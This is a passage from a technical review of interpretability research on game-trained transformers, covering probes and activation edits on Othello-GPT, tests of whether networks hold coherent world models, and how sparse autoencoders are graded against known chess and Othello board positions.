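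share = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The 1 in the denominator is exact because the moves fully determine the board. By this measure, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of what the simple predictor missed.

The discovery also made editing much simpler. A linear probe supplies a direction for each state of each square, and Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding the relevant direction at every layer. In the example, White is about to move, so turning E5 white means adding the direction for "E5 is mine". Over 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the step-by-step method. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These edits are more convincing than the original ones, which searched through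 many small adjustments and so might have found abnormal activations that happened to produce the desired output. Adding a single direction fixed beforehand leaves much less room for this.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the result in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, reading the board with 99% accuracy and making almost no errors even when they edited several discs at once. They tried many edit strengths for each test position, though, which makes it easier to find an edit that works. They also found that the 192 directions, three for each square, are not independent. A probe that learns one set of vectors for the squares and another for the three states, then combines them, reads the board equally well with little more than half as many parameters.

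### Correct labels in the wrong coordinates

Each square on an Othello board is black, white or empty. Anyone who had used these labels to grade linear probing on this network would have wrongly concluded that the method didn't work or that the network had barely learned the board. The labels were accurate, but the network doesn't represent the board in those terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

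The same can happen with any method that researchers score against known answers, including the sparse autoencoders since tested on Othello boards. If a method scores badly, either it has failed or the known answers are correct but labelled in unsuitable terms. A high score is easier to interpret, provided that it beats a baseline such as Garg's. If researchers try one set of labels after another until a probe succeeds, some set may fit by accident. The edits remove most of that worry here, because editing along the "mine" and "yours" directions also changed the predictions in the way the rules require.

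Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a similar problem outside board games. They trained a network to predict what an observer sees in Rayworld, an artificial world where two discs move and each view is a single row of pixels. Probes could read the discs' positions as ordinary coordinates, but edits based on those probes failed. Edits worked best when the probes' labels described each disc by its place and width in the row of pixels, which is closer to what the network had to predict.

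### When the network uses the board it contains

Othello-GPT's layers differ in how much they depend on the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) studied networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from a one-layer network about as accurately as from the first layer of the largest network, where its accuracy was 90.8%.

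To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers took a position with two possible moves and gave the network one of them. They then edited the activations at a single layer to represent the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should shift toward those it makes after the other move. The predictions shifted this way when the edit was made in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, and also in a network with four layers and one head. The edit had little effect in one-layer networks. It also failed in the last two layers of the largest network, although the probe recovered the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

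Part of the explanation may be that an edit near the end leaves too little computation to turn a new board into new moves, as Li and colleagues suggest for their own late edits. A one-layer network has the same problem, since its only layer is followed just by the final step that converts activations into predictions. Even so, the result clearly shows that information can be present without being used at the point where the probe finds it.

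Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same architecture on simplified versions of Othello. In one version, discs never turn over, so a disc's colour is determined by its square, and every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. The board could still be recovered with probes in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective, possibly because simpler rules offer easier ways to find the legal moves and the network then relies less on the board state that probes detect.

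Standard Othello may also allow such shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe reads all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's top-ranked moves are all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common towards the end. By then, few empty squares remain and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a rough cue such as being surrounded by the opponent's discs may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board after move 30 still works, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. The network apparently has more than one route to its predictions, which is one reason to doubt that it has a single coherent board.

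Some evidence suggests that the network has no second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes deleting the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of the three states at random. This test could have missed a copy in a non-linear form.

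Researchers know less about how the network computes the board. A person would update the position after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out 59 updates one after another. It has to work out each position from the whole list of moves in a few steps. Nanda and colleagues identified some of the parts:

- Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares the players have already used. Before these heads act, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy, and afterwards with 98.9%.
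- Some heads attend only to moves by the player who is about to move, and others only to the opponent's. This fits a board in terms of "mine" and "yours".
- The activations also record which discs the latest move has turned over. When the experimenters subtracted this signal for one disc, the network's predictions mostly matched the board on which that disc had not turned (0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit).

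These findings explain fairly well how the network recognises empty squares, but not how it works out who owns a disc that has been flipped several times. Researchers can check against exact answers whether the network represents the board and uses that representation, but they only partly know how it computes the board.

### Other models and other rules

All this evidence comes from networks with similar architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models with different architectures on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have about seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%.

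Yuan and Søgaard then asked whether different models represent the games in similar ways. They ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's last-layer activations into the other's. The supervised version learns the map from matched pairs of activations, taken after both models have processed the same moves. The unsupervised version doesn't use matched pairs. Instead, a second network learns to distinguish the converted activations from the other model's own, and the map is adjusted until that network can no longer distinguish them. On random games, the average cosine similarity after alignment was between 74% and 93% with matched pairs, and between 73% and 97% without them.

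The attraction of this method is that it requires no labels, so it can't go wrong as the black and white probes did. Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but there are reasons to doubt this:

- The scores compare the models with each other and never with the true board. Two models could agree because both represent the number of the move, or the last square played.
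- For the alignment, they used models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, the models in these comparisons still made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so they can hardly have tracked the board reliably.
- Fitting a map raises the similarity of unrelated vectors too, and the main results include no random baseline to show by how much.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, show how large this last effect can be. When they aligned the weights of two sets of probes by rotation, the similarity was above 0.9, but random matrices aligned the same way reached 0.68. Yuan and Søgaard aligned activations instead and tested the map on separate games, so the 0.68 figure doesn't carry over directly to their experiment. Still, it makes a similarity of 73% hard to interpret on its own. Their study is better evidence that many architectures can learn to predict legal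 moves than that they all contain the same board.

Chawla and colleagues extended the original findings by training networks on games with altered rules, such as one in which enclosed discs disappear instead of turning over. The rules of each game still determine the exact board, so probe readings can be checked against it. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" could read the board every time. In networks that learned two games at once, the directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as the directions from that game's own probe.

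### Tracking the board without planning ahead

None of this is planning, because the board depends only on moves already made. Looking ahead also could not have improved Othello-GPT's prediction of the next move, since a program picked every move in its training games at random. Papers on Othello-GPT often use the term "world model", which Chawla and colleagues use to mean only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state. In other parts of AI, the term refers to a model that predicts how a situation will develop.

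The championship network is more likely to contain plans, because it learned from the games of people who thought ahead. Li and colleagues compared the two networks by editing one square at a time and measuring how much the probability of the top-ranked move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while in the championship network many others mattered as well. This is consistent with the championship network having learned that good moves depend on the whole position, but it could have learned that by associating particular arrangements of discs with moves, without looking ahead. To find out whether it looks ahead, researchers would have to compare its activations with moves that the players had not yet made.

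## Does a readable board mean one coherent internal board?

Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and edits to that board change the moves it predicts. These findings don't show how the network computes the board, or that it keeps one board up to date and uses it for every move. It might apply hundreds of local rules of thumb, each covering a few squares and each sometimes wrong, and a probe could still read their combined result with 99% accuracy. The network might also respond differently to two games that have reached the same position, even though a probe reads the same board from both.

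### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, four interpretability researchers published an interim analysis arguing that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". They studied single neurons in its MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The researchers compared this vector with the directions of a board probe to find which squares the neuron pushes towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then looked for the moves that activate the neuron.

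One neuron in the second layer responds when the latest move is A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. These four squares run down one column from the top edge, so an opponent who has just played A4 has probably captured discs in that column. But the move may have captured discs in another direction and left B4 or C4 with the player about to move. The neuron still responds, and later layers have to correct the error. Part of its input comes from attention heads in the first layer, which pass on whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. If it doesn't, another neuron suppresses this one. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere.

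Other neurons help turn the board into predictions of legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a small group of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and barely affected the other squares. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps predict legal moves without any knowledge of the board because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

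The researchers could not rule out that a single compact algorithm operates alongside these rules. Two of them later contributed to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which measured how much such rules explain. For every MLP neuron, the team fitted a decision tree to predict its activity from the true board, the latest move and the discs just turned over, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, but its accuracy fell sharply when they deleted those neurons instead.

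The team also tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, they chose two different lines of discs that would each make a move there legal, then deleted the neurons that respond to the first line. Outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34.4% of positions that contained only the first line, compared with 7.9% of those that contained only the second. The neurons therefore have the specific effect that the rules predict. But in most positions with only the first line, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. The paper also cites an analysis of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit such rules.

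These experiments mainly concern how the network computes the board. They suggest that it combines many partial rules rather than replaying the game, but they give no reason to doubt that the board is present.

### Same position, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of coherence that uses only a network's predictions, without a probe. It applies wherever a finite set of states and fixed rules determine which sequences are valid. The test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and at least one different continuation after two that lead to different states.

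A small version of one of their examples shows why this is stricter than checking the next move. Two players drop discs into two columns that each hold three. A move is a column number, and it is legal unless that column is full.

| Moves so far | Discs in columns 1 and 2 | Legal next moves | Playing column 1 twice more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | legal |
| 2, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | legal |
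| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 or 2 | illegal |

A network that has learned the game should treat the first two histories alike and the third differently, although the difference appears only two moves later. A network that always gives each column a probability of one half has learned nothing about the board, but its next move is legal after all three histories. It also treats the first two alike, because its predictions never change. It fails only when it accepts two more discs in column 1 after the third history. Vafa and colleagues note that in a version with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a network that guesses uniformly would predict a legal move in more than 99% of states.

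They call the first requirement compression and the second distinction. To test compression, they took two histories that lead to the same state, sampled 30 continuations that the network accepts after one, and checked whether it also accepts them after the other. A single rejection counts as a failure. One of their measures of distinction is recall. It takes the continuations that are valid from one state but not from another, and gives the share that the network accepts after a history leading to the first state and rejects after a history leading to the second. Trained networks give every token some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%.

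The test checks whether the network's predictions depend only on the current state. If they did, the route to that state would make no difference. A failure therefore shows that something else about the history affects the output, but it doesn't show where in the network this happens or how.

### Othello openings and Manhattan streets

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on the two Othello networks released by Li and colleagues, and on transformers they had themselves trained to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence for the Manhattan transformers contained a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The researchers took the start and end points from records of New York taxi rides and generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks. The state in this task is the current intersection and the destination.

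By the usual measures, these networks had learned the city's layout. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time.

The researchers also forced detours by replacing a network's choice at random steps with the valid move or turn it ranked lowest, then letting it continue. The last column of the table gives the share of games or routes that stayed valid with detours at 10% of steps. Without detours, the share was at least 96% for every network.

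| Network | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The Othello network trained on random games passes the test almost perfectly, and researchers found the bag of heuristics in this kind of network. So a network can rely on many local rules and still treat different routes to the same position alike.

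The championship network fails, but its compression score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. It learned which moves good players choose, so it may give a legal but poor move a probability below 1%, just as it would an illegal one. If players tend to continue differently after two openings that lead to the same board, a small difference in probability could put a move above the threshold after one opening and below it after the other. The detour test doesn't depend on a threshold, though, and the network does badly there too. When 1% of its moves were replaced, only 70% of games remained fully legal. Any internal board it has is therefore unreliable in positions unlike those in its training games.

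The random-walk network is the clearest case of a readable state without coherent behaviour. The probe read its position correctly 99% of the time, and it scored perfectly on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, but it failed for half the states when they compared longer continuations. To illustrate its errors, they drew the street map that its routes implied. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a street only when a route took a turn that doesn't exist. The map had streets that left an intersection heading north-west but led east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because true routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one. But the map came entirely from the network's output, so it shows that the routes are inconsistent, not that the activations contain a distorted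 map.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, removed the need for a threshold. They trained 24 networks to predict chess moves and matched them against opponents designed to provoke illegal replies using only legal moves. All 24 networks made some illegal moves. The most effective opponent chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against it, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games, compared with 17.2% when the opponent played the legal moves the network rated most probable.

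Balogh and Jelasity used another opponent to test whether the networks use the board that a probe reads. This opponent chose the legal move that made the probe's reading least accurate. If a network relied on that board, this opponent should have caused more illegal replies than one that moved at random. Against the network just mentioned, it caused fewer, with an illegal reply in 54.1% of games compared with 67.3% for random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their networks. However, their probes read the last layer, and editing the board in the last two layers has little effect even in Othello-GPT. A chess network could have used its board in earlier layers without this test detecting it.

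### Planets, forces and new tasks

A more demanding test is whether the network uses the same states when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on small datasets and examined how they generalised. The way a network generalises reveals its inductive bias, which is its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another.

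Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

An automatic search for a formula that matched the network's answers returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one mass, through the cosine of a cosine. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

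For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its answers for other move sequences. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two sequences that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for this over many such datasets, and one fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.708. The pretrained network scored 0.624 for giving different answers to different boards, and the other scored 0.843. The pretrained network was especially likely to give the same answer for different boards that allow the same moves. In a related experiment, networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong but produced a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such a network recovers "enough of" the board to find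 those moves.

That appears to conflict with the probes, which read all 64 squares with 99% accuracy, and with some of the paper's other results. On the task of judging whether Black or White had more discs, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from random weights. Training on Othello had evidently taught the network something about the board that helped with a new task. The random-label results may not hold for the rest of the game, because all the test sequences were different orderings of one ten-move opening. Whether a network generalises by board after further training is also a separate question from whether it uses the board to predict moves.

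The orbit result drew a more direct reply. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which ones were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The reply's own transformers received simpler orbits as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training. Linear probes then looked for two kinds of quantity, the force at each moment and the geometry of the whole ellipse:

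| Positions available to the network | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and follow it, as Kepler did, and this gave better predictions than working from forces. Given only two positions, it can't fit an ellipse and represents the force instead. So a network that fails a test for Newton's physics may still have a coherent model of another kind, just as early linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because it represents the ownership of pieces instead of their colour. But Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed that these quantities are present in the network, but not that it uses them. They also trained new networks on simpler data, so the original network may still have learned a patchwork.

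### From boards to updates

Most of these tests examine each board position separately, but a player also knows how each move changes the board. Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents these changes, using 1,000 pairs of legal moves. Both moves in a pair started from the same position, but only one flipped a particular disc. A board probe's score for who owned that disc differed by 13.98 logits between the two moves, a change in the odds by a factor of about a million. The network's representation of a disc therefore changes when the rules require it, not merely because someone has moved.

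Cao and colleagues also studied illegal moves. When the network generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 115 contained an illegal move. They distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without enclosing any of the opponent's discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. They substituted illegal moves into legal games and trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5. On new games, one probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which also classified the type of violation, was 78% accurate and did worst on occupied squares.

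Their other detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next:

step length = ‖activations after this move − activations after the previous move‖

The researchers compared the length of each step with the usual length at that stage of a legal game, then compared the four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. Steps tended to be shorter after a violation. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 76% for moves that enclose nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of one type of sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to 75%. This is a weak detector, which caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones at the cut-off that best balanced misses and false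 alarms.

The steps may be shorter because the activations have less to change, rather than because the network registers a broken rule. A legal move always turns over at least one disc, whereas a move that encloses nothing leaves the rest of the board as it was. This difference would also explain why the detector works best for that violation. Comparing illegal moves with legal ones that turn over very few discs would help to separate the explanations. Cao and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so their results show that information about updates and legality is present, but not that the network uses it to follow the rules.

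### Why local rules can still produce a board

A network that can be described as a set of heuristics may still have an internal board. The circuit that adds two numbers in a computer chip consists of gates that each combine a few bits. No single gate performs addition, so the circuit could be described as a bag of local rules, but it is still an adder. However, an adder's gates follow a compact design and always give the right answer, while Othello-GPT's rules sometimes give wrong results that other rules have to correct.

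The architecture also makes a tidy procedure difficult. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, and that depends on earlier flips. But if a transformer completes each board in its sixth layer, only the layers after that can use the boards from earlier moves, which is too late to help build the current one. Such a network may not be able to do much better than to use rules that produce a good estimate from partial information, then correct it in later layers.

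The strongest evidence for a shared internal board comes from editing the network's activations. If separate rules led straight from the list of moves to each prediction, changing the activations along one square's direction should not alter the predicted legal moves on every line through that square, but in Othello-GPT it does. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated the experiment with newly trained linear probes and also obtained almost only moves that were legal on the edited board. The later pattern-detecting neurons must therefore draw on a shared representation, whatever mixture of rules produced it. The edits show directly that the network uses this representation, which neither the compression test nor the fine-tuning experiments can show. However, this evidence comes from the network trained on random games, and it does not extend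 to the taxi networks, whose researchers probed the current intersection but did not edit it.

This affects what counts as a right answer when testing whether interpretability tools can explain how Othello-GPT computes the board. A tool may return several hundred small rules with exceptions, and that untidiness would not be a sign of failure.

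## Grading sparse autoencoders against board positions

Researchers can work out the exact position in a board game without looking inside the network, so they can use it to grade a tool that nobody has told what to look for. The main tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, with its learned dictionary of features. When researchers train one on a language model, they have no list of the features it ought to find. (InterpBench avoids the same problem for circuits by planting them.)

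Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures. They count how many features are active at once, since a short list is easier to interpret. They also put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders can do well on standard measures without learning much. They trained autoencoders on language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or held close to their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well another model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

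### A chess network trained on game records

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character, and predict the next character. The smaller network has eight layers and 25 million parameters. Its moves are legal 99.6% of the time, and it won 46% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at level 0. All 100 games that Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying memorised games.

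Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece, using the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked on Othello-GPT. Other probes predicted whether White was a weak player (Elo below 1550) or a strong one (above 2050). Lichess records the players' ratings, but the networks' input never included them.

| Network | Squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
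| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |

Edits to the activations showed that the networks use information about both the board and the players' skill. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The smaller network's moves were legal on a board without the piece 41% of the time before the edit and 90% after it. To raise the players' apparent skill, he added the average difference between activations from strong players' games and weak players' games. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the smaller network's win rate from 15.7% to 31.3%. Random openings resemble weak play, so the unedited network may have been predicting weak moves to match.

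### Two scores for a dictionary of features

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations after the sixth layer of the eight-layer chess network and Othello-GPT. They graded them against lists of yes-or-no facts about the board. The chess list has 768 entries of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of square and kind of piece. The Othello list has 128. A second chess list covers strategic facts, such as whether the player to move is in check or can fork two major pieces.

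The first score, coverage, measures whether the dictionary contains a separate feature for each fact. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the highest value it ever reaches. Its match with a fact is an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the feature is on) and recall (how often the feature is on when the fact is true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

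coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g max_i F1(feature i, fact g)

Here G is the list of facts and |G| is its length. Coverage is the average, over all facts in G, of the score of the dictionary's best feature for each fact. It is calculated for several values of t, and the best result is used.

Suppose that White has a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions, and that one feature tends to respond to it. With invented numbers, its scores might be:

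| Threshold t | Positions where on | Of these, with the knight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 186 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

At a threshold of 0, this feature adds 0.85 to the sum for coverage, unless another feature matches the fact better.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures whether the features together reveal the whole position. Karvonen and colleagues first used 1,000 games to label each feature with every fact that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they then predicted that a fact was true whenever any feature with that label was on, and compared the predicted pieces with the real ones:

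reconstruction = average over test positions of F1(predicted pieces, true pieces)

The feature in the example can't help at a threshold of 0, because its precision is too low. At 0.2 it gets the label "white knight on f3", but it misses the knight in 56 positions. Other features can detect the knights it misses. One might respond only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. It would add little to coverage, since it would miss many knights on f3, but it would be a reliable sign of both pieces when on.

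### How the autoencoders scored

These are the best scores for the positions of the pieces:

| Score | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board without labels, but they rarely had one clean feature per fact. An appendix gives lower best scores for chess, 0.41 and 0.67, which are still far above those for the random network. The random network scored low partly because the researchers left out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so the length of the game record is enough to place them. An autoencoder trained on the chess network's first layer, where probes find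 very little of the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction when starting squares were included and 0.01 when they were left out.

The Othello coverage figure of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao and colleagues reused the scoring program and found that it divides by 192 facts, although only 128 remain once empty squares are left out. No autoencoder can therefore score above 0.667. If the original figure has the same flaw, the corrected value is 0.78. The probe's score of 0.99 is above the 0.667 limit, so it must have been calculated differently, and the table exaggerates the gap between autoencoders and probes. The error lowers all the autoencoders' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

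The strategic facts are harder to interpret. The best autoencoder features had an F1 score of 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins, but even linear probes managed only 0.68 and 0.67. The network may not represent these facts linearly, or at all, so an autoencoder can hardly be blamed for missing them. Some high scores are also weak evidence:

- Autoencoders scored a perfect 1.00 for detecting check. But the game record marks each check with a plus sign, so a feature that responds to the sign would do just as well as one that detects the attack on the king.
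- For whether the player to move still has a queen, coverage was 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one. A queen is more likely to have left the board as the game goes on, so the move number is a good guide.
- For whether the player can give check, coverage was 0.54 on the trained network and 0.52 on the random one. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 for any fact that is true in 35% of positions.

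### Features that nobody listed

Both scores depend on the researchers' choice of facts, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for something the network uses but nobody listed adds nothing to either score. For example, the chess network represents player skill, and changing that representation alters how well the network plays. But the listed facts all describe the current board, and two players of very different strength can reach the same position, so an autoencoder would get no credit for finding a perfect skill feature. The team also found a feature that responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, which gets no credit because the list contains no such fact.

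A feature's grade also depends on how the board facts are worded. Another feature seemed to respond to a knight on either e2 or e7. The researchers suspect that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which means e7 when White is about to move and e2 when Black is. They took activations only from just before White's moves, so this feature could match the fact "black knight on e7". If they had used both players' turns and labelled the pieces by colour, the feature would have seemed wrong about half the time, just as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT did.

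A low score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are bad. Even a high score doesn't show that the network uses them, because the scores are computed without changing the activations. Karvonen's edits give some evidence that the network uses its representation of the pieces' positions, but they used directions from probes, not the autoencoders' features.

### Choosing between training methods

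Researchers mostly want such scores in order to compare ways of training autoencoders. The standard method penalises the sum of all the feature activations. This encourages the autoencoder to use few features, but it also makes each activation smaller than it should be for an accurate reconstruction. Counting the active features would avoid this, but training adjusts weights gradually, and a count gives it no gradual change to follow. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, p-annealing, starts with the sum and moves towards the count:

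penalty = λ × Σ_i (activation of feature i)^p

When p is 1, this is the ordinary sum, so one feature with an activation of 4 adds as much as four features with an activation of 1. When p is 0.2, the single feature adds about 1.3 and the four still add 4, so using one strong feature results in a much smaller penalty. Starting with a low p tended to trap training in poor solutions, so the researchers kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. Lowering p changes the size of the sum, so at each step they also adjusted λ to keep the strength of the penalty about the same on recent data.

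Autoencoders trained this way had better coverage than standard ones. Gated autoencoders, which determine separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, did about as well but need 50% more computation each time they run. Dictionaries with 8,192 features also had better board scores than those with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures did not show.

### Do the rankings hold for language models?

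Nobody appears to have ranked the same methods on both board positions and language-model tests and measured how well the rankings agree, so the best evidence comes from partial comparisons. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders with eight measures, mainly on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. It included p-annealing but not the board scores, which can't be applied to ordinary text.

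Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested one method in both settings in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. An ordinary autoencoder with a large dictionary may replace a general feature, such as one for punctuation marks, with separate features for commas and full stops. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations with its first few features alone, then with progressively larger sets, which encourages it to keep the general features.

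| Comparison | Board positions | *SAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| p-annealing and standard | p-annealing better | p-annealing better on five of eight measures |
| p-annealing and gated | similar coverage | each better on some measures |
| Larger dictionary | better | better reconstruction, but usually worse at separating concepts |
| Matryoshka and others | similar, or slightly worse with many active features | Matryoshka best on five of eight measures |

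The board scores would have given no reason to pick Matryoshka, although results in both settings show that the standard method can be improved. An exception is the measure in *SAEBench* most like coverage, which tests how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a language or a profession. Standard autoencoders with more than 200 active features scored highest on it.

Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the language-model tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests and advised against using two, both of which delete the features linked to a concept and check what else changes. Scores on these two could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. One of them also ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the known features of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Matryoshka autoencoders had led on both tests.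 When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, the measures ranked them almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08, so no board score could have agreed with every measure.

However, Matryoshka autoencoders also did best outside those two tests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees so that a specific feature could be active only if a more general one was. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best. But in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where 3,200 features were active independently of one another, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered less than a tenth of the features, about as many as two other types did, while a fourth type recovered 43%.

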